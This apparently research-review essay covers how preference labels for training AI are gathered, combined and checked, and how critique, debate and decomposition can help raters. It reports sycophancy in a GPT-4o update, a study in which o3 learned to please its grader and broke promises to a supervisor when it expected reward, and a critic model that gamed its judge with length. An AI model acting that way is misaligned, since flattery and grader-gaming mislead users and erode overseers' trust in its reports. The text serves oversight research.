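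The time limit can't explain the increase by itself, because raters had the same three minutes for both versions of the model. It could have made the increase larger, though. Looking up an invented quotation takes longer than noticing that an argument contradicts itself, so a longer limit might have helped raters more with the trained model. Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit, so the size of this effect is unknown.

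Labellers' working conditions also vary widely, from the lawyers who made quick comparisons in *JudgmentBench* to the experts who spent most of an hour ranking three research reports. Wen and colleagues' figures are probably too high for labelling as careful as the experts', but there is no clear reason to think they are too high for quick votes on a website.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found higher ratings alongside worse content. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction score. In a marketplace test, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (true statements chosen to mislead). The same training can therefore produce both higher satisfaction and more misleading language, although this doesn't establish that the misleading language earned the higher scores.

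### The ChatGPT update that users liked

OpenAI had a similar problem with a commercial product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The new version flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

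Before release, automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well.

A thumbs-up records that somebody liked an answer, but people can like answers that aren't good for them. The trial with users also relied on what people liked at the time, so it could not detect when this happened.

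OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had changed several things at once and did not report the effect of removing only the new reward, so the episode can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

This failure was also relatively easy to notice. Flattery becomes obvious once enough people compare their experiences, and OpenAI recognised the problem within days. A model that learned to make false claims in a specialised field could please its users for much longer before anyone noticed.

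### Learning what the grader wants

Besides drifting towards whatever earned a high score, a model could also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader will reward and producing it. (A grader is any process that scores a model's outputs, such as a reward model or a set of automatic tests.) Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. When the grader is systematically wrong, their behaviour differs and the reward-seeking model scores higher.

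In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, found a way to test whether a model is reward-seeking. They trained two copies of a model, each on its own set of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The model is reward-seeking if its behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference in both cases.

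They applied this to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model's choices favored the grader more strongly as the run went on. Its choices between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

They then repeated the experiment with honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise. In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

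| Stage of training | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to how often the late version broke its promise before it saw any of the documents. The larger change was the fall to 9%, even though the documents said that leadership wanted the task finished. The late version could be honest, but its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward.

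This evidence comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks. The coding style clearly increased on two of the four main tests, but results on the others were mixed. Training on invented documents may also change a model in unintended ways, although the researchers checked several alternative explanations and none accounted for the trend.

Højmark and colleagues did not test training on preference labels. If that training has the same effect, correcting raters' known biases one at a time will not be enough, because a model that can predict its grader could exploit a mistake even if it had never been rewarded for doing so.

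## Combining fallible judgements into a reference standard

A company that doesn't trust single labels can collect several for each pair of outputs and combine them into a reference standard. The cheapest way is to take a vote. The company can also give more weight to raters who seem reliable, or have raters discuss the pairs they disagree about. How much these methods help depends on why the raters were wrong.

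### Taking a vote

Suppose three raters each pick the better of two outputs 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right (0.6³, or 21.6%) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%), for a total of 64.8%. Adding more raters moves this figure towards 100%, as Condorcet proved in 1785. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more raters moves the figure towards zero.

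Most datasets contain pairs of both kinds. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on half the pairs and 40% of the time on the other half.

| Raters per pair | Majority right, easy half | Majority right, hard half | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 66.2% |
| 11 | 99.97% | 24.7% | 62.3% |

Going from three raters to eleven would cost almost four times as much and make the labels worse, because the easy pairs had little room to improve.

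Raters' errors are also rarely independent. If any two raters' errors have a correlation of r, then n raters are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. This comes from the variance of an average. When each error has a variance of 1, the average of n correlated errors has a variance of (1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and the formula gives the number of independent errors whose average would vary by the same amount. At r = 0.3, ten raters count as 2.7. Even a million count as only 3.3, because the result can never exceed 1/r. The formula is exact for averages of scores and a rough guide for votes.

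Raters' errors can be correlated even if the raters don't influence one another. In the example with easy and hard pairs, the correlation across the whole dataset is 0.27 because a pair that one rater gets wrong is probably a hard one that others will get wrong too. Shared instructions and a shared taste for long answers would raise the correlation further.

### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

A vote counts every rater equally, which wastes information if some are better than others. Measuring how good they are normally requires the right answers, which the company doesn't have. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that doesn't need those answers. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as estimating the hidden true labels and the raters' reliability together.

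Suppose five raters, P to T, judge six pairs of outputs.

| Pair | P | Q | R | S | T | Share of votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | B | 80% |
| 2 | B | B | B | A | B | 20% |
| 3 | A | A | B | A | A | 80% |
| 4 | B | B | A | B | A | 40% |
| 5 | A | A | A | B | B | 60% |
| 6 | A | A | B | B | B | 40% |

The algorithm starts by using the vote shares as probabilities, so A has an 80% chance of being the better answer in pair 1.

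Next it estimates each rater's accuracy by averaging the probabilities of the answers that rater gave. For P, these are 80, 80, 80, 60, 60 and 40%, an average of 66.7%. Q gets the same score, R and S get 56.7%, and T gets 53.3%.

The algorithm then recalculates the probabilities with these accuracies. Someone who is right 66.7% of the time is right twice as often as wrong, so a vote from P or Q doubles the odds of the answer it supports. A vote from R or S multiplies the odds by 1.31 and one from T by 1.14. In pair 6, P and Q chose A, while the majority, R, S and T, chose B. The odds in favour of A are therefore (2 × 2) / (1.31 × 1.31 × 1.14), or about 2.05, so the algorithm now favours A with a probability of 67%.

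It repeats the last two steps until the numbers settle. The probability of A in pair 6 rises to 94% in the second round and 99.8% in the third. By then the estimates have P and Q almost always right, R and S guessing, and T doing worse than guessing. (This is a simplified version. The full algorithm also estimates how common each answer is and gives each rater a separate error rate for each true answer, so it can allow for someone who calls too many outputs harmful.)

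P and Q score well because they always agree with each other. If raters make mistakes independently, this agreement is good evidence that P and Q are accurate, since two careless raters would be unlikely to match on all six pairs. But if they agree because they use the same misleading cue, their agreement is not evidence of accuracy.

Now suppose that P and Q check the facts and are right about every pair, while R, S and T always pick the longer answer, which is worse in three of the six pairs. In those three, the longer answer wins by three votes to two, so the algorithm starts by giving it a 60% probability of being better. It then estimates that R, S and T are 80% accurate and that P and Q are 70% accurate. The longer answer's probability rises to 92% after one round and 99.99% after two. A plain vote would make the same three mistakes, but the company could see that the raters had split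 three to two.

Later versions of the algorithm don't fully solve this. GLAD, published in 2009, adds a difficulty for each item, but its formula treats the hardest possible item as one on which raters guess, so it can't represent an item that most competent raters get wrong. Knowing a few correct answers helps more. If the company knew the right answer to one of the three disputed pairs, the algorithm would favour P and Q's answers on the other two. A real dataset would need more than one known answer, and these would have to be for pairs on which the shared cue misleads people.

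### Medical tests without a perfect standard

Medical researchers have the same problem when they assess a test for a disease that no existing test can detect for certain. With three imperfect tests, they have seven unknowns: how common the disease is, how often each test detects it in sick people, and how often each test clears healthy people. Three yes-or-no tests can produce eight patterns of results. The shares of patients with each pattern must add up to 100%, so they provide seven independent numbers, which is usually enough to solve for the seven unknowns without knowing which patients were ill. Two tests are too few because they provide only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

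This works only if the tests err independently. If two of them react to the same harmless substance, they will produce false positives in the same healthy patients, and the calculation will count their agreement as evidence of disease. The raters who always picked the longer answer likewise agreed because they shared a source of error.

An imperfect standard can also make a better test look worse than it is. Suppose a new test is right 95% of the time and researchers score it against an older one that is right 85% of the time, with independent errors. The two agree in 81.5% of cases, so the new test appears 81.5% accurate. A test that copied every mistake of the older one would appear perfect.

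### Specialists who discuss their disagreements

A colleague can point out something a rater overlooked, which a vote can't do. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment*, Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues (2020) describe how three retina specialists settled the diagnoses for 499 photographs of the back of the eye, a process medical researchers call adjudication. The specialists were looking for diabetic retinopathy, a common cause of blindness, and for other diseases that can look like it. Developers use reference standards like this to test AI systems that read such photographs.

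Each of the three specialists first labelled every photograph alone. They agreed on 329 (66%), and those labels became final. They then took turns reviewing the other 170. On each turn, a specialist wrote an explanation in a shared discussion thread and could change the diagnosis. Discussion of a case ended when all three agreed or after each had taken five turns.

Some of these disagreements had a clear solution. For example, new blood vessels around the optic nerve are a sign of advanced disease, but in some photographs a specialist could detect them only by switching on a dark-red filter. A doctor who learns this can look again and see the vessels. The final record doesn't show whether a doctor changed their mind because they saw the vessels or because they gave in to a colleague.

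The rule for ending a case gives some reason to worry that specialists gave in, because one who still disagreed on the fourth turn could end the case by changing a label. The rule for starting a case is also a limitation. The specialists never discussed the 329 photographs on which they already agreed, so if all three missed the same thing, nobody looked again. In the breast biopsy study, by contrast, one specialist's dissent led the other two to recognise a cancer they had missed.

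Schaekermann and colleagues also tested whether the written discussions could teach other people. Ten less specialised eye-care professionals labelled 36 difficult photographs and then saw which ones they had got wrong. Some also read the specialists' discussions, and this group better understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis. On 36 new photographs, they were also significantly more accurate for one of four diseases. The specialists had written the answer key too, so "more accurate" means closer to the specialists' view.

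### Research proposals and the confidence filter

Research proposals are a harder test for discussion, because there is no filter to switch on. For TASTE, the benchmark of AI safety proposals, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. They recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience and assigned four to each question. The researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes to read and score each proposal and another four to discuss it.

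Baig and colleagues checked a researcher's preferences against those of the other pair, who had discussed the same proposals separately. Two people guessing would agree 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The headline rise in agreement, from 53% to 68%, compares all preferences before discussion with only the strongly held ones afterwards. Across all preferences, agreement fell from 53% to 49% after discussion. Among strongly held preferences, it rose from 59% to 68%, but each figure comes from only about 60 or 70 comparisons, so chance could account for the difference.

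Discussion may have helped researchers work out which of their opinions to trust, even if it didn't improve the opinions on average. Baig and colleagues suggest that the discussion added something new, because averaging each confident researcher's original score with their partner's gave only 57% agreement. But that comparison used researchers who were confident before the discussion, while the 68% comes from those who were confident afterwards. The two groups of preferences could differ for reasons unrelated to what anybody said.

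### Truth or conformity?

If two people agree after discussing a proposal, one may have persuaded the other with a good argument or worn them down. The TASTE design partly addresses this by checking each label against people who were not in the conversation, so a forceful researcher could change a partner's score but could not influence the other pair.

A conversation could also properly resolve some of the disagreements in the transcripts, since about a third came from misreading, confusing text or not knowing about earlier research. The researchers didn't always converge. In one case, one preferred a simple proposal as a sensible first step and the other thought it lacked novelty. They agreed to disagree, and their rankings barely changed.

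Agreement between separate pairs still doesn't prove accuracy, because all ten researchers came from two organisations in the same field, and two pairs could independently arrive at the same fashionable opinion. Someone would have to carry out the projects to find out which were better, and even then might wait years to learn whether the results made AI safer. An easier experiment would use proposals for short AI studies whose results already exist, and test whether discussion raised the share of correct predictions or only made people agree more.

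Schaekermann and colleagues cite evidence that groups can reach more accurate decisions through discussion, both in general intelligence tasks and in medical diagnosis. It is therefore reasonable to try discussion when some participants know or notice things that others don't. The evidence gives less reason to expect discussion to help when everyone is relying on the same weak information.

### What filtering does to hard cases

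TASTE keeps a preference only if a researcher held it strongly after discussion and the two scores differed by at least two points. This left 166 pairs. One proposal appeared in 40 of them, so Baig and colleagues capped each proposal at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of these labels.

The filters improve the labels largely by removing the difficult choices. Three proposals for each of 45 questions make 135 possible pairs that answer the same question, and the benchmark includes at most 18 of them. The benchmark's other 74 pairs compare proposals for different questions, and their labels come from scores that a researcher gave separately. A research manager choosing between three similar plans would care most about the kind of pair that the filters removed.

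This is a sensible way to build a test, since a label that other experts reject half the time is useless for marking a model's answers. But the 77% doesn't measure how well researchers judge proposals in general. Filtering by confidence also keeps pairs that seem easy but are hard.

The 77% is uncertain. For many pairs, no single researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, so the estimate uses scores drawn separately for each proposal, often from two different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. Removing the four most common proposals lowers the estimate to 70%. Only six of the ten researchers supplied labels, and one of them supplied about 40%. On 16 pairs, most of the researchers who checked the label preferred the other proposal.

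An earlier part of the project did not use these filters. Researchers compared AI-written proposals with human ones, without discussion or confidence ratings, and chose the AI's about half the time. They also agreed with one another only about half the time, and Baig and colleagues concluded that the result was mostly noise. Raters who can't tell the proposals apart would also split about evenly, so the result is not good evidence that AI had caught up with people.

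### How models score against these labels

Baig and colleagues tested 19 AI models on the 92 pairs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst, with 41%. A model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20, so most of the ranking could be luck. Newer models did not clearly do better. The small, older Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56%, ahead of the much stronger Claude Opus 5 at 51%, and OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, all scored 48%.

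The models struggled at least partly because they applied a different standard from the researchers. Both were instructed to judge each proposal on its merits and ignore how well it answered the original question, but the models often went by the question anyway. Fable 5 matched the labels on 69% of pairs written for different questions and 31% of pairs written for the same question. Hiding the question raised five leading models' accuracy on same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, although there were only 18 such pairs.

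The comparison with people is also uneven, because the researchers who scored 77% had discussed the proposals with a partner, while the lower-scoring models each judged alone. A model could score above 77%. By the formula that links agreement to accuracy, 77% agreement means that the labels and the researchers who checked them are each right about 87% of the time. A model that always picked the better proposal would then score about 87%, and one that scored 60% would be right about 64% of the time. If the researchers share mistakes, the labels are less accurate than this.

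Models look much better when experimental results determine the score. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems and measured how much computing each needed to reach a given result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This doesn't show that the TASTE labels are wrong, because designing a series of experiments on a fixed problem is a different skill from choosing between proposals, and Baig and colleagues did not test Opus 5.5. But a low score on TASTE is weak evidence that a model has poor research judgement in general.

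### Scoring against a rubric

A company could also try to make raters agree by giving them a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each, such as identifying the right clause in a contract. Some rubrics also deduct points for mistakes such as invented facts. In *JudgmentBench*, the study of lawyers and legal documents, Yang and colleagues tested rubrics against preferences by having the same group of lawyers compare documents on some tasks and score them with an expert-written rubric on others. The documents were intended to represent three levels of quality.

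| | Preferences | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements collected | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Intended better document came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation with the intended ranking, after pooling judgements | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The gap looks far larger in the pooled rankings than in single judgements because majority voting amplifies a modest difference in accuracy. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels. If each comparison is independently right 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority is right only about 64% of the time.

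The rubrics did badly mainly because documents of different quality received the same score on about three-quarters of individual criteria. When the scores did differ, the better document more often got the higher one. The rubrics listed what a competent answer should contain, and most documents apparently did equally well or badly on those points. The study tested only one set of rubrics, and others written to capture depth of analysis or handling of ambiguity might do better.

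In Yang and colleagues' experiment with reversed lengths, about two-thirds of the advantage over chance in lawyers' preferences was associated with length. The remaining third would put preferences at about 56%, barely ahead of the rubrics' 54.2%. The comparison is rough because nobody ran the length experiment for rubrics, but preferences may have beaten rubrics largely because rubrics gave lawyers less opportunity to reward length.

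Pooling makes this more serious. If 17 lawyers all lean towards the longer document, their combined ranking will be very consistent, and it will match the intended ranking whenever the better documents happen to be longer. We can't tell from the 0.908 how the method would perform on documents of equal length.

Rubrics also make judgements easier to check, which these figures don't measure. A low rubric score comes with a list of the criteria that the document failed, so a second lawyer can check each one, whereas a preference comes with no reasons to check. Yang and colleagues suggest combining the two by having raters go through a rubric before choosing between documents. They have not tested this, but it could slow down raters who would otherwise choose on a quick impression.

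### Keeping the spread of labels

Votes, algorithms and adjudication all aim to produce a single label. Whether a company should want one depends on what the disagreement is about, and Chew and colleagues offer a way to break it down. They write each label as a sum:

label = true value + difficulty of the item + the rater's habits + passing noise

They illustrate the three kinds of error with people checking factual claims. In the first example, two raters mark a false claim (that a recent study proves coffee cures depression) as "unverifiable" both times they are asked. This error comes from the item. In the second, a rater without medical knowledge consistently rejects a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures, which is a habit of that rater. In the third, a rater correctly says one time that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, but gets it wrong another time, perhaps because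 of tiredness.

Averaging many labels removes the passing noise, and also the effect of the raters' habits if those habits push in different directions. It doesn't remove the error caused by the item's difficulty, because that term is the same for every rater, so even a unanimous panel would get the coffee claim wrong.

Some tasks have no single true value. Chew and colleagues therefore include a second version of the model, in which the true value can differ between raters, and a statistical check of which version fits a dataset better. They tried the approach on a dataset in which raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, and found evidence of all the sources of variation they proposed. They intend the check to help developers decide whether to combine labels, model each rater separately or keep the whole distribution of labels.

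A company that already has several labels per pair can keep the distribution of labels without collecting more. Suppose ten raters split nine to one over one pair of answers and six to four over another. A majority vote turns both splits into the same label. If the company trains its reward model on all 20 labels, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of about 2.2 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second.

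That is the right result when raters choose between two stories about a bear and a seal, since six readers in ten really do prefer one of them, but not when four raters in ten missed a misattributed sugar limit. The false answer would get a reward almost as high as the correct one, even though looking up the source would settle the disagreement. Forcing a consensus causes the opposite problem. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores for chatbot replies hides the fact that one of them required an explicit disclaimer and another did not.

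Discussion can help separate the two cases. A specialist who learns about the dark-red filter has a reason to change the diagnosis. Two researchers who value novelty differently can understand each other and still keep their scores. A company could therefore record labels before and after discussion, along with the reasons for any change, and train on the spread that remains. This would still miss errors that nobody noticed. For example, if all ten raters accept the wrong sugar limit, they have nothing to discuss and the spread is zero.

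## Helping raters with AI critique, debate and task decomposition

If every rater misses the same mistake, collecting more of their labels won't reveal it. Researchers in scalable oversight instead try to help each rater judge better, usually with an AI model, so that people can supervise work they couldn't assess alone. A rater with one minute and no search engine can't spot the misattributed sugar limits, but probably could if a model pointed to the World Health Organization's page.

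The main methods are critique, in which a model points out flaws; debate, in which two models argue and the rater picks a winner; and decomposition, which splits a task into parts the rater can check. Each method works only if the rater can judge the resulting critiques, arguments or parts well.

### A model points out flaws

In critique, a model reads a question and an answer and lists possible flaws. The rater checks each one, discards any that are wrong, and then rates the answer. The rater no longer has to find the flaws, but must still judge which ones are real and how much they matter. A short list can also mislead the rater, because the model may have missed the worst flaw.

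In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) gave labelers critiques written by a model. The labelers found more flaws in every type of answer and took only slightly longer. The increase was largest for minor flaws, but they also found more major and critical ones. They edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used, and they rated the answers lower. These findings don't establish that the lower ratings were more accurate, since a list of trivial faults can also lower the rating of a good answer.

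Computer code allows a clearer test, because people can usually establish whether a bug exists. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained critic models at OpenAI to review code written by AI. The critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. They also found hundreds of errors that the original raters had missed in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless", even though most of those tasks did not involve code.

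People preferred the critics' reviews to human reviews in 63% of cases. This is weaker evidence because it also relies on preference labels, and people could prefer a confident review for the same reasons they might prefer a confident answer.

The critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but reported fewer imaginary ones. The contractors therefore contributed mostly by rejecting false alarms.

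### Showing evidence or a verdict

How a model presents its findings can determine whether they help. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied this with 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Crowd workers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers compared their answers with those of high-quality human raters.

An AI fact-checker that could search the web matched this reference standard on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual crowd workers. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unaided workers was right 71.3% of the time. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

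The team then showed separate groups of workers different parts of the AI's output for the low-confidence sentences.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Search results and quoted evidence | Helped | No clear effect |
| Verdict and confidence score | Helped | Hurt |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Helped | Hurt |
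| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Only the quoted evidence significantly improved raters' overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It gave them something to check without telling them what to conclude. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, about 15 points above their unaided accuracy. But the AI was wrong on two in five sentences, so a drop in accuracy of about 22 points on those would cancel the gain.

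When several workers with this evidence voted on each low-confidence sentence, accuracy across the full set reached 91.3%. But by a later round, the pool of workers had more practice, and individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing workers the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate. A company that tests an assistant only once could therefore keep using it after it has started to reduce accuracy.

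### Critiques of critiques

A critique can also be too hard for the rater to judge. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, propose adding a layer in which the rater compares two critiques of the same pair of answers. They expect this to be easier because the critiques have already identified the important steps.

They tested the idea with 32 Chinese graduates and multiple-choice exam questions. On school mathematics, graduates who answered alone got 66.3% right. Those who first saw two other people's answers got 82.5%, and those who also saw two critiques of the answers got 90.6%. However, each added form of help also added more people's work. A majority vote among five separate answers, which took about the same total effort, was right 81.8% of the time. Pooling more people's work could therefore explain almost two-thirds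 of the gain.

The researchers then had AI models write the answers and critiques for harder questions. On one set of 64 mathematics questions, the graduates got 43.8% right alone and 70.3% after reading a model's answers and critiques. The model scored 64.1% when it did the same final step itself. A six-point lead on 64 questions could easily be chance, and another layer of critiques lowered the graduates' score to 65.6%. The experiment shows that people can do much better with a model's critiques than alone, but it is weak evidence that they can do better than the model.

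### Two models argue

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an AI safety method in 2018. Two copies of a model defend different answers to the same question. They take turns responding to each other's arguments for several rounds, and then a judge chooses the winner, which earns the reward in training.

Debate relies on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If one debater attributes the sugar limits to the World Health Organization, the other can quote the organization's actual recommendation, and the judge has to settle only that point. The judge must still recognise who is right, and not simply favour the more fluent debater.

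*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from experiments on debate. In early experiments, short debates about reading passages didn't make judges more accurate. Debate worked better in later experiments where the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues used this setup in 2024 and found that debate helped both people and weaker AI models, and that making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate.

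The same team also tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Persuasive skill helped the judges only when there was an opponent. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in *Confirmation bias* that stronger consultants made Khan's judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often.

Hiding a text from the judge is a convenient way to simulate a gap in expertise, but this gap is unusually easy to close because a debater can quote the missing sentence. A rater who lacks years of medical training may not understand the decisive argument even after reading it.

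Carro and colleagues therefore ran debates without a hidden text. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while in a consultancy group it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

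The rise within the debate group is statistically significant, but that group started lower, so it had more room to improve. Its final score corresponds to 53 correct choices out of 92, which someone flipping a coin could plausibly get. Chance could also explain its final lead of nine points over the consultancy group. The debates probably corrected more beliefs than they made wrong, but many people were still wrong afterwards.

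Combining judges helped. In an analysis of groups, a vote weighted by each person's confidence was right 65.3% of the time after the debate, up from 45.8% before. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Confident judgements were right more often. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all judgements after the debate were right, compared with 75% of the roughly one quarter made with confidence of at least 85 out of 100.

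AI judges benefited less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate helped AI judges only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also cite a comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues, in which debate did best for a given gap in ability, but success in all four games fell as the supervised system became stronger.

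### Training with a debate

Debate may be more useful during training, when a model has many chances to learn what its judge overlooks. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), using mathematics problems and a weaker AI model as the judge. They trained one model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution after reading the criticism. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the rest.

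Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell, as in the earlier experiments on over-optimisation. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed high for much longer. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Staying high for longer matters more than the modest two-point gain in peak accuracy, because developers without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

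In early attempts, the critic learned to write longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit their judge unless developers restrict them. People often favour length too, so debates with human judges might need similar limits, though the experiment did not test this. It also used mathematics problems, which have right answers that a skilled critic can often demonstrate in a few lines.

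### Splitting the task into parts

In decomposition, a person or a model breaks a hard question into smaller ones, the rater answers those, and a rule combines the answers. Suppose a research report's conclusion holds only if ten claims are true. A rater who can't judge the whole report could compare each claim with its source and accept the report only if all ten pass. This assumes that the rater can judge each claim, that the list leaves out nothing important, and that the rule for combining the answers is right.

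Requiring a report to pass every check keeps out most bad reports but also rejects many good ones, because small errors add up. If the rater judges each claim correctly 95% of the time and makes mistakes independently, a sound report passes all ten checks only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and a report with one false claim passes about 3% of the time.

Other methods often include some decomposition. The fact-checker in Jain and colleagues' study split each sentence into separate claims before searching for evidence. A debate also narrows a large question to the point on which the two sides disagree.

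### Testing a method on non-experts

Researchers usually test these methods with sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose a task on which a model knows more than non-experts but experts can still establish the answer, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether the rater ended up right. The non-experts use the model and the oversight method without help from the experts, and the researchers score their answers against the experts'. The name comes from the model's position between the non-experts and the experts.

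Bowman and colleagues ran an early test in 2022 using factual exam questions and long reading passages. People who could talk to a model did better than the model alone or people without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on the factual questions, people who sent the model more than one message were less likely to answer correctly. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

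That simple strategy can produce a high score. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right on 70% of those questions and 70% of the rest. The person gets 30% right from knowledge and another 49% by copying the model (0.7 × 0.7), for a total of 79%. The person beats the model without any ability to spot its mistakes, and the advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person does.

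Sandwiching also needs accurate expert answers, because errors in them distort the scores, as they do in evaluations of medical tests. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the experts are right 75% of the time, and the non-experts' mistakes are independent of the experts'. If a method raises the non-experts' accuracy from 70% to 90%, their agreement with the experts rises only from 60% to 70%, so the results show only half of the improvement.

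The results are therefore most reliable for questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and least reliable where experts disagree, as the three psychiatrists did about chatbot replies. Even tests that appear factual need checking. Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements for their debates themselves, and no subject experts verified them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that people solved after the model's training data ended, so that the researchers would know the answers but the model would not.

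### Does it beat asking the model?

A useful method should do better than open consultancy, in which the rater sees a strong model's answer and reasons. Open consultancy is harder to beat than ordinary consultancy because the model chooses which answer to defend, while in ordinary consultancy researchers assign it the wrong one half the time. If a model is right 75% of the time, a rater who always agrees with it will score 75% in open consultancy but only 50% in ordinary consultancy.

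Recchia and colleagues compared two methods with open consultancy. Their questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each with help from GPT-3.5. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had chosen the questions so that its initial answer was right on three of the four. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it.

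Participants averaged 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, still below the model's 75%. Those who read both arguments scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments did seem to help on questions where the model was wrong, which is encouraging, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

Participants answered correctly in only 72 of the 192 cases where the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the right answer by questioning it in different ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that such questioning might fail against a model whose false answers were consistent.

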